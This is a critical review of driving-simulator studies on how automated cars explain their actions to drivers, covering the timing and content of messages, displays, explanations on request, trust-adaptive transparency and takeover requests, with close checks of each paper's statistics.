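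The simulator recorded collisions, speeding, traffic-light violations, missed stop signs, driving time and how often the car strayed over the edge of the road. Only straying differed between the groups. The 16 drivers who heard the action alone strayed an average of 2.81 times (45 in all), while those who heard both action and reason strayed an average of 1.06 times (17 in all). When the car did not announce its action, drivers who heard a reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", kept to the road about as well as drivers who heard nothing. The abstract's claim that reasons led to better driving therefore holds only in comparison with the action-only message.

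The difference between 45 and 17 is large, but it was the only one found among six outcomes. If six independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. A common correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it to 0.8%. The reported F(1, 60) = 6.92 gives a p-value of about 0.011, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur about 1.1% of the time if the messages had no effect. The finding narrowly misses the stricter threshold, so it needs to be replicated.

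Drivers who heard a reason, with or without the action, rated the car as more intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable (24.32 against 21.35 on the combined index). But according to the paper, drivers felt best when they heard the reason alone and worst when they heard both the action and the reason.

As printed, the figures for feelings do not fit that account. A higher score is supposed to mean better feelings, but the combined message scored 15.57 and the message without the action scored 11.75. The paper also describes the index as an average of three ten-point ratings, which could not exceed 10. The figures are most likely sums of the raw ratings for "anxious", "annoyed" and "frustrated", in which case higher is worse and they agree with the text. Either way, the printed p-value of less than 0.001 is wrong, because F(1, 60) = 5.90 corresponds to about 0.02. Drivers probably did dislike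 the combined message, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

Driving was safest with the message that drivers liked least. This can happen because the feelings index measures how tense or irritated drivers were, while keeping to the road depends partly on whether they were paying attention. Hearing about an obstacle can make a driver both tense and careful. A company that chose its messages by customer satisfaction alone might drop the safest one.

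Koo and colleagues suggest that hearing only "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which the car never took over. They also suggest that the combined sentence overloaded people. Both suggestions are guesses, because they measured neither the drivers' sense of responsibility nor their workload. The overload explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that drivers who heard the combined sentence strayed least.

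A supervising driver could also check the message "Obstacle ahead" by looking at the road, but the experiment could not test this advantage because the car braked only when there was a real hazard.

### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du and colleagues gave all the explanations the same structure but varied their timing. In one drive, the car explained its action seven seconds beforehand, as in "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." In another, it spoke within a second after acting, as in "Roadway obstruction, changed lanes." In a third, it explained what it planned to do and then asked for approval, which the participant gave or refused aloud. In the fourth drive, the car said nothing.

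Participants gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained its actions before taking them. It scored significantly higher than the silent car (p = 0.013), the car that explained afterwards (p = 0.018) and the car that asked for approval (p = 0.04). When the researchers averaged the ratings for explanations before and after the action, the result did not differ significantly from the rating for the silent car (p = 0.48).

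The preference ratings, which combined adjectives such as "smart", "efficient" and "dependable", were also higher for the early explanation than for silence or the request for approval. According to the paper's summary, people also preferred early explanations to late ones, but the paper reports no preference comparison between those two.

Neither anxiety nor workload differed significantly between the drives, although the researchers write in their discussion that early explanations lowered both. Workload averaged only 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, and anxiety 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, so neither could have fallen much. The participants had no driving to do and had been told that the car could drive safely on its own. The result therefore provides little evidence about how explanations affect someone who has to watch the road while listening to them.

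Asking for approval produced mixed results. People rated the car that asked as less intelligent than the one that explained and then acted (p = 0.041). But when they ranked the four methods by trust at the end of the session, they placed the request for approval about level with the early explanation, and both above silence and the late explanation. The ranking form described each method in a line of text, so people may have liked the idea of having a say more than the experience of it. These results matter for designs such as Kridalukmana's, in which the agent needs permission to change lanes.

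Each drive had different events, which weakens all these comparisons. The car that explained early slowed for an oversized vehicle, avoided heavy traffic and stopped for a police car. The car that asked for approval dealt with a police car, a vehicle with its hazard lights on and a stretch of road where it could not detect the lane markings. The request "Unclear lane lines, reroute?" reveals a weakness in the car's vision, which alone could lower trust. The researchers varied the order of the drives, but this doesn't separate the effect of the timing from that of the events.

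Nor can the ratings show whether the trust was calibrated. The car made no mistakes, and participants could not have corrected one.

Seven seconds is also a long warning, since a car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in that time. An agent can announce a change of route that early, but not its response to a jaywalker who has just stepped off the kerb. The announcements in the Koo experiment, which came about a second from the braking, are closer to the timing possible in an emergency.

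### When the car says nothing

Hamid and colleagues asked whether a car needs to comment on every event. Their 41 participants rode twice through six kinds of event. On one ride, the car announced each event immediately. On the other, the researchers had scripted it to announce an approaching emergency vehicle immediately, wait 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and stay silent about a pedestrian crossing, a work zone and a mild slowdown.

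People felt much less interrupted by selective speech (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale) and judged it somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50). Trust was almost the same, at 4.96 and 4.95. They rated selective speech less useful (3.71 against 4.51), entirely because of the events on which the car stayed silent. Some drop on those events was to be expected, since people were rating the usefulness of a message they never received.

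Delaying messages about the drop-off point or arrival time gave the clearest benefit. People found the delayed messages less intrusive and more appropriate, with no significant loss of usefulness. Unlike a red-light warning, this information is still useful 20 seconds later.

The pedestrian crossing is closest to a supervising driver's situation, because the passenger was watching the road. Silence was rated no more appropriate than speech (4.46 against 4.66) and far less useful (2.39 against 4.71), although the researchers had reasoned that a watching passenger could see the pedestrian and needed no commentary. One participant objected that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event". Unlike a passenger, a supervising driver needs that evidence to decide whether to brake.

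Responses to the emergency-vehicle message give some idea of how unstable these ratings are. The car played the same recording at the same moment on both rides, yet people rated it slightly more interrupting on the ride where the car otherwise spoke less (2.46 against 1.90, p = 0.036). Either the surrounding silence made the message stand out, or differences of about half a point can arise by chance in this kind of study.

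### More information on the display

Unlike speech, a display can continuously show what the agent perceives. Li and colleagues had 29 people take three automated drives, each with a different display. The black-box version showed only the road. The standard version added speed and navigation on a centre screen. The enhanced version also drew the car's intended path on the windscreen as a dashed blue line, and filled the centre screen with camera views, laser-scanner points and an image with objects labelled by software. In every drive, the agent handled a car ahead that slowed suddenly and a pedestrian who stepped onto a crossing.

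The paper's main claim is that the enhanced display raised perceived usefulness by 28.5%, improved trust and reduced mental load. The table shows that its results section does not support this.

| Measure | Results section | Discussion and conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, out of 5 | Standard 4.3, enhanced 3.6, black box 3.1 | Enhanced highest |
| Difficulty of use | Median 3 for enhanced, 2 for standard; not a significant difference | Enhanced easiest |
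| Effort to understand the prompts | No overall difference (p = 0.27), then more effort with enhanced than with standard (p < 0.001) | No difference in the discussion; substantially higher load with enhanced in the conclusion |
| Pupil width | Widest with standard | Widest with the black box in one passage, with standard in another |
| Braking by participants | No significant difference | No significant difference |

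The usefulness figures may have the labels for the standard and enhanced displays swapped. Swapping them back would match the order in the discussion but wouldn't explain the 28.5%, because no two of the three printed means differ by that percentage. Without a correction, readers can't tell from the paper which of these two displays people found more useful, though the figures and the discussion both rank the black box last.

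The claim about trust has a different problem, because none of the four questions about the displays concerned trust. They covered whether the system helped with driving, whether its functions were useful, whether it was difficult to use and how much effort it took to understand its prompts. Participants also answered only after all three drives, so they had to remember which display was which.

The braking data are easier to interpret. Of the 29 people, 11 braked at least once with the black box, 11 with the standard display and 8 with the enhanced one. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance, and tests of how often, how long and how hard people braked found no significant differences either. The displays therefore had no measurable effect on braking, although people's opinions of them differed. Even a clear drop in braking would have been hard to judge, because the agent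 needed no help in these drives, and a display that discouraged people from braking here might also discourage them when the agent had missed the pedestrian.

People made fewer saccades within the marked regions with the black box than with the standard display (p = 0.006), and they spent less total time in fixations with the enhanced display than with the standard one (p = 0.03). Li and colleagues said in advance that fewer saccades and shorter fixations would indicate more trust. They later interpreted the few saccades with the black box as a sign that people had stopped monitoring, and the short fixations with the enhanced display as efficient processing. Either interpretation may be true, but a second measure is needed to tell whether these eye movements reflect trust or inattention. Pupil width is also ambiguous, because pupils shrink in brighter light and the enhanced display may have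 been brighter.

The dashed line deserves a better test because it is a forward explanation that drivers can see without looking down. It reached 10 metres ahead of the car, a distance the car covers in 1.8 seconds at 20 km/h, the speed limit in the overtaking event. That is much less notice than the seven seconds Du and colleagues gave drivers in the Michigan simulator.

### Understanding against workload

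None of these experiments tested whether participants understood what the car had detected or what it was about to do. They therefore provide little evidence about the trade-off designers often describe, in which a fuller explanation helps people understand the agent but takes more effort to absorb. Hamid and colleagues already paused the ride after each event for a questionnaire, and could easily have added a question about the pedestrian.

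The evidence on workload is hardly better. Du and colleagues found no difference in workload, but their participants had almost nothing to do, and Li and colleagues' results conflict. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) nevertheless cites Koo's work as showing that a steady supply of explanations can overload drivers and distract them from driving. Koo's experiment with the four braking messages did not measure workload.

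An explanation takes effort to hear, but it may save passengers effort elsewhere, because silence can also be demanding. In the When2Talk experiment, passengers' pupils widened by 0.16 mm on average when the pedestrian crossed and the car said nothing, and narrowed by 0.06 mm when it spoke. The difference at the work zone was smaller but in the same direction. Passengers may have had to work out for themselves why the car was slowing, or they may have found an unexplained stop for a pedestrian more alarming.

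Which effect is larger probably depends on what else the person is doing. A driver steering through traffic has less attention to spare for a sentence than a passenger. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, describes mixed findings on how partial automation affects workload even without explanations. A useful experiment would give supervising drivers a real monitoring task, measure their workload, and ask what they think the agent has seen.

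### What other studies repeat

The best-supported finding is that people prefer a car that explains itself before acting to one that says nothing. Du and colleagues review two earlier experiments that support this. In one, by Koo and others in 2016, reasons given in advance lowered anxiety and raised drivers' alertness and sense of control. In the other, by Forster and colleagues in 2017, a car that announced its actions aloud earned higher ratings for trust and usability. The higher ratings for reasons in the first Koo experiment also support the finding, though they concern content more than timing. These studies used different levels of automation, which makes their agreement more convincing.

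The evidence that explaining before works better than explaining after comes mainly from the 32 people in the Michigan study. A 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues found that explanations given after a takeover request did not significantly raise trust. This is consistent with the Michigan result, but the experiment did not include early explanations for comparison. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a paper by Haspiel and colleagues for the same preference. Haspiel's 2018 paper on explanations and trust shares six of its seven authors with the Michigan study, so it is not an independent replication.

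Findings on anxiety are mixed. Giving reasons early reduced anxiety in the later Koo experiment but made no difference in the Michigan one, and the combined message seems to have made drivers more anxious in the first Koo experiment. Du and colleagues suggest that unexplained braking unsettles people more when they are partly in control, but no one has tested this directly.

The finding most directly relevant to safety is that hearing only the car's action leads drivers to stray off the road, but it comes from one comparison between two groups of 16. The other three experiments could not test it because their participants did not steer. Those experiments also did not measure takeover times or let participants ask for an explanation.

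Prior trust influenced the ratings in two separate samples. Among the When2Talk passengers, those who already trusted automated vehicles were much more favourable to selective speech (prior trust had a correlation of 0.79 with its advantage in appropriateness). A simulated-driving study of 232 people in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) also found higher ratings among people with more prior trust and expertise, and errors in the explanations lowered ratings of the car's driving even though the driving was identical. Average ratings therefore depend partly on who took part, and the four main samples were all young, with mean ages between 21 and 27. Koo and colleagues point out that older drivers may react more slowly, which would matter most for a message that arrives one second before the car brakes.

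## Simulator experiments on explanations given on request

With explanation on demand, a car braking for a junction might announce only "Slowing down". A driver who can't see why the car is braking can ask for the reason, and one who can see the red light doesn't have to listen to it. The designer doesn't have to guess in advance which drivers will want the reason.

The main objection to explanation on request is that people ask only when something strikes them as odd. On this argument, it suits actions the driver has already noticed but fails when the agent wrongly does nothing, such as when it misses a red light and the driver has nothing to ask about. Asking also takes time. If the question takes one second and the answer three, a car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres before the driver knows the reason.

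### An agent that waits to be asked

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, tested such an agent on 30 drivers with a mean age of about 25. Each took two simulated drives of about seven minutes in a car that mostly drove itself but sometimes asked them to take over, for example at roadworks or in fog. In the first drive, a humanoid robot volunteered what was happening and why. In the second, a different robot volunteered only what was happening, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice at each event. The robots told 15 of the drivers only true things, but a third of the information they gave the other 15 was false. The drivers noticed the difference, rating the system's accuracy at 5.73 out of 7 in the first group and 4.87 in the second.

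The drivers rarely asked for more. Nine of the 30 never did, and only three asked at all five events in the drive. Drivers with the inaccurate robot asked about as often as the others (p = 0.67 for the number of requests, p = 0.81 for the number of events), although they had more reason to check. That fits the objection, but the tests look faulty. Both have the same t value, 2.05, which matches neither p-value. That value is the usual significance threshold for comparing two groups of 15, so someone probably copied the wrong figure from the software's output.

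Drivers' trust ratings on a 12-item questionnaire did not differ significantly with the robot's accuracy (p = 0.17) or with whether it volunteered its reasons or waited to be asked (p = 0.71). Eighteen drivers preferred the robot that volunteered its reasons and 12 preferred the one that waited, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Drivers had a clearer idea of how to deal with the robot that waited and thought it responded faster, but they also reported more effort with it (p = 0.05). Some liked the sense of control, while others said that the missing reasons made them anxious or that asking could be dangerous when they had to take over quickly.

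### Nine refusals

Taylor and colleagues measured behavioural trust by counting how often drivers complied with takeover requests. Drivers had been told they could refuse, and the car avoided the obstacle if they did. When the robot gave its reasons unprompted, drivers with the accurate and inaccurate robots complied about equally (p = 0.63). When it gave them only on request, drivers with the inaccurate robot complied less than those with the accurate one (p = 0.035). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the unprompted reasons kept drivers from adjusting their trust to the robot's reliability, and suggest that saying less might prevent overtrust.

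This conclusion rests on very few refusals: drivers took over 231 times and refused nine times. (The paper gives both three and four takeover events per drive, but only four fits this total.) The distribution of the refusals can be worked out from the test statistics. With the robot that volunteered reasons, five drivers refused once each, three in one group and two in the other. With the robot that waited, four drivers refused once each, all in the inaccurate group. Refusals in that group rose from two or three to four, while those in the accurate group fell from two or three to none. At least half of the contrast therefore comes from drivers complying more with the accurate robot, and the rest comes from one or two drivers becoming warier of the inaccurate one. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives p = 0.10 for the difference between four of 15 drivers refusing in the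 inaccurate group and none in the accurate group.

A refusal to take over is also hard to interpret, because the driver may distrust the robot's warning or may trust the car to cope without help. Since the requests concerned real hazards, taking over was the safe response whatever the driver thought of the robot.

The result for takeover times is clearer. Drivers took over in 2.45 seconds on average with the inaccurate robots and 1.54 seconds with the accurate ones (p = 0.037). Whether the robots gave reasons unasked made no significant difference (p = 0.91). Taylor and colleagues think the slower drivers were checking the road against what they had heard, which would be a sensible reason for the delay.

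After taking over from an inaccurate robot, drivers reached a top speed about 5 km/h higher in the drive where the robot volunteered reasons than in the other drive (interaction p = 0.032). Taylor and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But how the robot explained itself had no significant effect on average speed, minimum speed or steering, and the drive with volunteered reasons always came first.

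The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order is a limitation. They chose it so that drivers would know what they could ask for in the second drive. They alternated the routes and the two robots, but any difference between the two ways of explaining could still come from practice.

They also acknowledge that drivers who did not ask heard fewer false statements, and so had less chance to notice that the robot was inaccurate. They argue that the first drive had already formed the drivers' opinion. If so, the second drive partly measured trust in the robot from the first. A cleaner experiment would show drivers a few sample explanations beforehand, as the researchers suggest, and then vary the order. It would also include a drive without any explanation, which this one lacked.

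### What people ask a car

Drivers in that experiment could only request a fixed script. In *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025) let people ask a language model any question. Participants sat at a laptop, watched 30-second videos of crashes and near-crashes, and imagined being passengers in a driverless car.

In a first study, 17 people asked a researcher posing as the car more than 300 questions. About 24% of the questions concerned repairing trust after an incident, such as whether anyone was hurt, and 23% concerned how the car works and what it can do. Some were questions a supervising driver might have, such as "Was the light green when you turned?" People had few or no questions about videos in which nothing went wrong, and the researchers left such videos out of the next study. In this study, people mostly became curious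 after the incident, when it was too late for a supervising driver to prevent it.

The second study divided 83 people among four conditions and tested what they understood about the videos. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, answered the questions.

| What people received | Median quiz score | Questions asked | Share directly about the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 56.74 | – | – |
| Answers to their questions | 58.33 | 346 | 42% |
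| Written explanation | 65.07 | – | – |
| Written explanation and answers | 65.07 | 366 | 29% |

Answering participants' questions without giving them a written explanation did not significantly improve their understanding compared with the video alone. A written explanation did, and letting participants ask further questions brought no significant additional improvement. Participants who were given only answers seem not to have known what to ask, and more than half of their questions were about other things.

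The quiz favoured the written explanation, though, because its correct answers came from the same expert notes. People in the two conditions with the explanation had just read many of those answers. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much it would help drivers if a car explained itself without being asked. The finding that people left to ask for themselves missed much of the relevant information is more likely to hold in a car.

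The model's answers about the videos were 95% accurate, but only because the researchers had given it the expert notes. On general questions about automated cars, its accuracy was 61% in one condition and 48% in the other. A newer model would probably do better on the general questions, but it would still need the driving agent's records to explain a particular decision. This study had no driving agent, because the videos showed people driving. When one participant asked why the car had come so close to the vehicle ahead, the model replied that its attention had been on communication, which was presumably true of the human driver. Molaei and colleagues therefore tested whether people learn from accurate answers, but left open whether a car can faithfully explain its own decisions.

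Other studies put language models in cars for different purposes. The agent in *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) talks to Level 3 drivers to keep them alert. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), an agent called CARA stays silent until the driver says its name. Drivers asked it for driving guidance 19 times, including whether they could overtake, and asked 78 miscellaneous questions, some about the time or a game of 20 questions. Users of the GPT-4 system in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) reported more trust after trying it, but this doesn't establish whether their trust was warranted.

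### Adapting to who is driving

An agent could also decide for itself how much to say. *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* (Wang, 2024), a dissertation by one of Taylor's co-authors at Virginia Tech, includes two relevant simulator experiments. In the first, 24 drivers tried four agents that differed in speech style and in whether they had a robot body. Drivers preferred the conversational agents and drove better with them, but the robots distracted them visually. Both agents in the 2023 study were robots, so some of its drivers may have been looking at the robot instead of the road.

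In the second experiment, 39 drivers used three adaptive agents, designed around whether the person or the automation was in control. Drivers liked getting more information, but it seems to have slowed their braking or steering when a hazard appeared. In the summary for general readers, Wang writes that responses "slowed down", but in the technical abstract only that they "might be degraded". As in Koo's experiment with the braking messages, the version drivers liked best was not the safest. If the effect is real, an agent that answers every question in full could satisfy its driver and still make the car less safe.

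### Adapting to trust and workload

A more ambitious agent would estimate the driver's state of mind and adjust its transparency to match. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built such a controller for an online game about searching buildings, so their results are not evidence about driving.

Players searched 15 buildings in each mission, and on average half of them held gunmen. Searching a building took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. A robot that was right 70% of the time recommended which armour to wear. At low transparency, it gave only its finding and the recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger it had sensed, and high transparency added seven thermal images that players could judge for themselves.

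The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the relevant states are hidden and must be inferred. The hidden states are the player's trust and workload, each either low or high. In the model, an action consists of the robot's recommendation, whether its previous recommendation was right, and the level of transparency, but the controller can choose only the transparency. It observes whether the player follows the recommendation and how long the decision takes.

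Akash and colleagues fitted the model to data from 196 players. Players in the high-trust state follow the recommendation 98% of the time, and players in the low-trust state reject it 99.7% of the time. If the controller assigns equal probability to both states and the player then rejects the recommendation, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of high trust to 0.021 / (0.021 + 0.997), or about 2%. The model's estimate of trust therefore depends almost entirely on the player's latest response. Response times indicate workload less clearly, though times under about 1.2 seconds suggest that it is low.

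The controller chooses the transparency level with the best expected total reward over the coming decisions, where the reward for each is

R = ζ × R_T + (1 − ζ) × R_W.

R_T is minus the number of seconds lost because of the choice of armour, and R_W is minus the number of seconds spent deciding. The designer sets the weight ζ between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours correct decisions over quick ones.

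The formula does not reward trust for its own sake. When the robot reports no gunmen, it is wrong 30% of the time, so light armour adds an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 for heavy armour. A player who sees only the robot's report should therefore choose heavy armour even when it reports no gunmen. Light armour is the better choice only if the images confirm the report. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, the controller shows the images when it estimates a very high probability that the player's trust is high, to stop the player from following a bad recommendation. With ζ at 0.5, it never shows them, because looking at them takes too long.

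In tests on another 197 players, constant high transparency led to the best decisions, and constant low or medium transparency led to the quickest. The adaptive versions fell between high and low transparency on both measures, so designers could use them to choose a compromise. The version with ζ at 0.91 led to better but slower decisions than constant medium transparency. An agent that switched levels at random would probably also have fallen between high and low, but Akash and colleagues did not test one, so it is unclear how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

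The method would be harder to use in a car. The players responded to a recommendation at every building, but a supervising driver may go twenty minutes without touching the controls. During that time the driver could be trusting the system with good reason, trusting it too much, or asleep.

Researchers have taken steps towards a version for driving. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) cites a model of the same type for trust and workload in Level 2 automation, and Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, cite two driving papers from 2020 on adapting to drivers' trust. In their own simulator experiment, with 20 people using Level 3 automation, they estimated trust, perceived risk and workload from whether the automation was switched on and from drivers' ratings at stop signs and red lights. Each estimate was a range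 of possible values. For 11 of the 15 drivers in the reported results, the range agreed with the driver's own ratings at least 75% of the time. The method also predicted whether a driver would be using the automation a minute later, scoring 0.82 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.

The automation in that experiment never made a mistake, and Jeevanandam and Jain leave acting on the trust estimates for future work. Doing so would also require an estimate of how much trust the agent deserves at that moment. Akash and colleagues could supply one because they had set the robot's accuracy at 70% themselves. An agent that misreads a traffic light without detecting the error would have no basis for telling the driver more.

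## Experiments on whether explanations improve takeovers

When a Level 3 agent requests a takeover, an explanation could help the driver understand the problem sooner, but listening to it takes some of the few seconds available. Researchers have tried giving information after the takeover, in the request itself, and on a display that shows the agent's uncertainty before any request. The uncertainty displays have produced the most encouraging results, although a bar or symbol does not explain why the agent is uncertain.

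### From the request to the brake

A takeover request is usually a sound. The driver then looks at the road, takes in the situation, puts hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals, and brakes or steers. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first response, but researchers disagree about what counts as a response. Some use the first press of a pedal, while *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) uses the press of a "takeover" button. Lead time, which the designer sets, runs from the request to the moment the car would reach the hazard.

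*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found mean takeover times between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds in different studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. A short time is not always a good sign. Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?*, describe an experiment by Gold and colleagues that compared lead times of five and seven seconds. Drivers with five seconds reacted faster but took over less well. Researchers therefore also use other measures:

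- Time to collision is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 60 metres that closes at 20 metres per second leaves 3 seconds. The minimum is the lowest value during the takeover, and a higher minimum means a safer margin.
- Steering and braking quality covers how hard the driver brakes, how sharply the car moves sideways and how much room it leaves around the obstacle.
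- A missed takeover is one in which the driver does not respond in time, or at all.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a review by McDonald and colleagues, which found that most studies report only averages. This is a weakness because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. The review also concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they respond to emergencies in manual driving. In the most promising models, drivers act once they have accumulated enough evidence of a hazard. A message that names the hazard might supply some of that evidence before the driver sees it on the road.

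The table shows a car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary obstacle. The lead time is seven seconds, as in the simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025). The braking time is the average from the systematic review, and the earlier times are assumptions.

| Step | Seconds after the request | Distance left | How an explanation could help | How it could delay the driver |
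|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request sounds | 0 | 194 m | Gives the hazard straight away | The driver waits for the sentence to end |
| Eyes reach the road | 0.8 | 172 m | Points to the right place | Text keeps the eyes inside the car |
| Driver understands the situation | 0.8–2.7 | 172–119 m | Saves searching | The driver checks the message against the road |
| Hands and feet reach the controls | 1.8 | 144 m | Makes clear that the request is real | Little effect |
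| Braking starts | 2.7 | 119 m | Helps choose between braking and steering | A long message is still playing |

A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 64 metres to stop from this speed. The driver can wait until 4.7 seconds after the request and still stop in time, which leaves the average driver two seconds to spare. At 150 words a minute, "Roadworks ahead" takes less than a second to say, while a ten-word sentence takes four. A driver who brakes while the longer sentence is playing still stops in time, but one who hears it out and brakes a second later hits the obstacle at about 37 km/h.

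The steps of a takeover take longer when nothing is urgent. Wiehr and colleagues cite timings of 3 to 4 seconds until the driver looks at the road, 7 to 8 until the driver has confirmed the takeover with hands and feet in place, and 12 to 15 until the driver first glances at the mirror and instruments. *Getting the Driver back into the Loop* similarly summarises earlier research as showing that drivers can steady the car within a few seconds in simple traffic, but that tactical decisions benefit from more time. An explanation helps more with choosing a lane than with staying in one, so it is better suited to longer handovers.

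### Reasons given after the takeover

In a 2018 simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues, 40 people each took over from the automation three times, in situations whose causes varied in how obvious they were. Only half of them were told the reason for each takeover request afterwards.

People who received explanations felt they better understood the system and why they had to take over. The explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance. After the roadworks takeover, however, trust fell among people who had received an explanation and stayed level among the others. That drop may have been sensible, since they had just learned that the agent could not handle roadworks.

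With 20 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. Drivers can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. To test understanding, researchers could ask drivers which stretches of a new route will trigger a takeover request, or check whether people who have heard the reasons handle a later takeover better.

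### Early notice and late explanations

Wiehr and colleagues tested explanations given before or during the takeover. Their 23 participants, aged 21 to 29, played a number game on a tablet while the car drove towards a construction zone and another vehicle nearby behaved dangerously. A beep 15 seconds before the zone signalled them to take over. In two of the four versions, a voice gave a general notice 15 seconds before the beep, and in one of these it also gave an explanation.

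| Version | Average rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | Time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Early notice, then beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Early notice with explanation, then beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

Participants clearly preferred an early notice. Adding the explanation to it did not significantly change the ranking (p = 0.65). Participants reported about twice as much time pressure on average with the explanation as without it. Wiehr and colleagues found a significant difference in time pressure across the four versions but did not test these two separately. Eight people found the early explanation too long or too full of information. Trust and the other workload ratings did not differ significantly.

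The wording probably contributed to this. The English version of the explanation about an erratic car is 35 words long and includes a remark that the car's driver "may be ill or drunk". A driver taking over needs to know which car to avoid, but doesn't need a guess about its driver. At 150 words a minute, the explanation lasts 14 seconds, so when it followed the beep, it filled almost all the time available for the takeover. One participant knew from the beep what to do but said, "I forgot because the explanation distracted me."

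Wiehr and colleagues report no takeover times, so the experiment shows what people liked, not how well they drove. They had planned for 48 participants, but the pandemic closed the university. They also concede that no agent can realistically predict 30 seconds ahead that someone nearby will run a red light. Their early notice is practical for mapped roadworks but much less so for another driver's sudden mistake.

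Two earlier findings that they review are consistent with this. An early sound led drivers to look at the road more before the handover and to stop their other task sooner. Early spoken and visual guidance on a suitable manoeuvre led to faster responses and longer times to collision. In both cases the drivers had more time as well as more information, or received advice on what to do, so the findings provide little evidence that reasons themselves help.

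*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (2026) cites research in which cues for the required action shortened takeover time, while more information about the hazard improved situation awareness, as measured by eye movements. An instruction may therefore get the driver to brake sooner, while a description of the hazard helps the driver judge what to do after that. In Koo's experiment with the braking messages, drivers who heard only the action strayed off the road most, but the car was announcing its own braking, not asking the driver to brake.

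People can also like information that does not help them. In *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles*, Colley, Gruler and colleagues (2021) showed 225 people online either one of eight designs or a version without the extra information, with about 25 people per version. Abstract information in the request improved ratings but not objective measures of situation awareness. Participants watched a monitor and had no car to control, so the result does not extend to braking or steering. Körber's participants reported that they understood more but took no test, so this result is a reason to treat their reports with caution.

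### Coloured lights at Delft

In *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance*, el Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues (2023) at Delft University of Technology measured how quickly 45 drivers aged 18 to 28 responded to takeover requests. All heard a sound that repeated until they reacted. One group of 15 received only the sound. The other two groups also saw cabin lights, red for one group and blue for the other, and a display showing a drawing of a brake pedal and the word "Brake".

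Colour is a cue, not an explanation. Red light can attract attention or suggest urgency, but it does not convey that the car ahead has stopped. The word "Brake" is an instruction and does not give a reason either.

The drivers played Angry Birds on a phone until the agent asked them to take over. It did this four times, always because traffic ahead had slowed or stopped. The table gives average response times in seconds.

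| Request | Sound only | Red light and display | Blue light and display |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.07 | 3.32 | 3.64 |
| Second | 3.08 | 2.46 | 2.63 |
| Third | 3.20 | 2.45 | 2.80 |
| Fourth | 2.95 | 2.17 | 2.70 |

Drivers with the lights and display responded faster to every request than drivers with sound alone, and the difference was significant for the first and third requests. The red and blue versions did not differ significantly for any request. Both versions also included the instruction, so only the comparison between them isolates the effect of hue. The gain over sound alone could come from the lights, the instruction or both.

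The size of the gain is uncertain. The paper reports overall averages of 3.23 seconds for sound, 2.81 for red and 3.08 for blue, but the four rows above them average 3.33, 2.60 and 2.94. Missing data may explain this discrepancy. The p-value of 0.023 for the overall difference is harder to explain, because the reported averages and spreads give a value above 0.1. The results for the separate requests are more consistent with one another.

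Even when drivers responded sooner, they rarely took over in time. A takeover counted as successful only if the time to collision stayed at or above two seconds, because the automation braked below that. Drivers succeeded in 7.5% of takeovers with sound alone, 26% with red and 11.25% with blue. El Jouhri and colleagues found no significant differences, but they report a p-value of 0.892 for red against blue, which is too high for a gap of that size and is probably a mistake.

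These success rates depend heavily on the two-second rule. At 100 km/h, a stationary queue 150 metres ahead is 5.4 seconds away, so the automation would brake 3.4 seconds after the request. Drivers with sound alone took 3.20 seconds on average in the queue scenario of the third request, only 0.2 seconds before the automation would brake. El Jouhri and colleagues acknowledge that the rule was too cautious because it ignores how hard each car is already braking.

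Most participants believed they had handled the takeovers themselves when the automation had in fact braked for them. This misunderstanding was most common with sound alone, because the coloured lights switched off when the automation took back control. An explanation after the event would be useful here, because a sentence such as "The car braked because you responded late" would correct the driver's mistaken belief about how much time was available.

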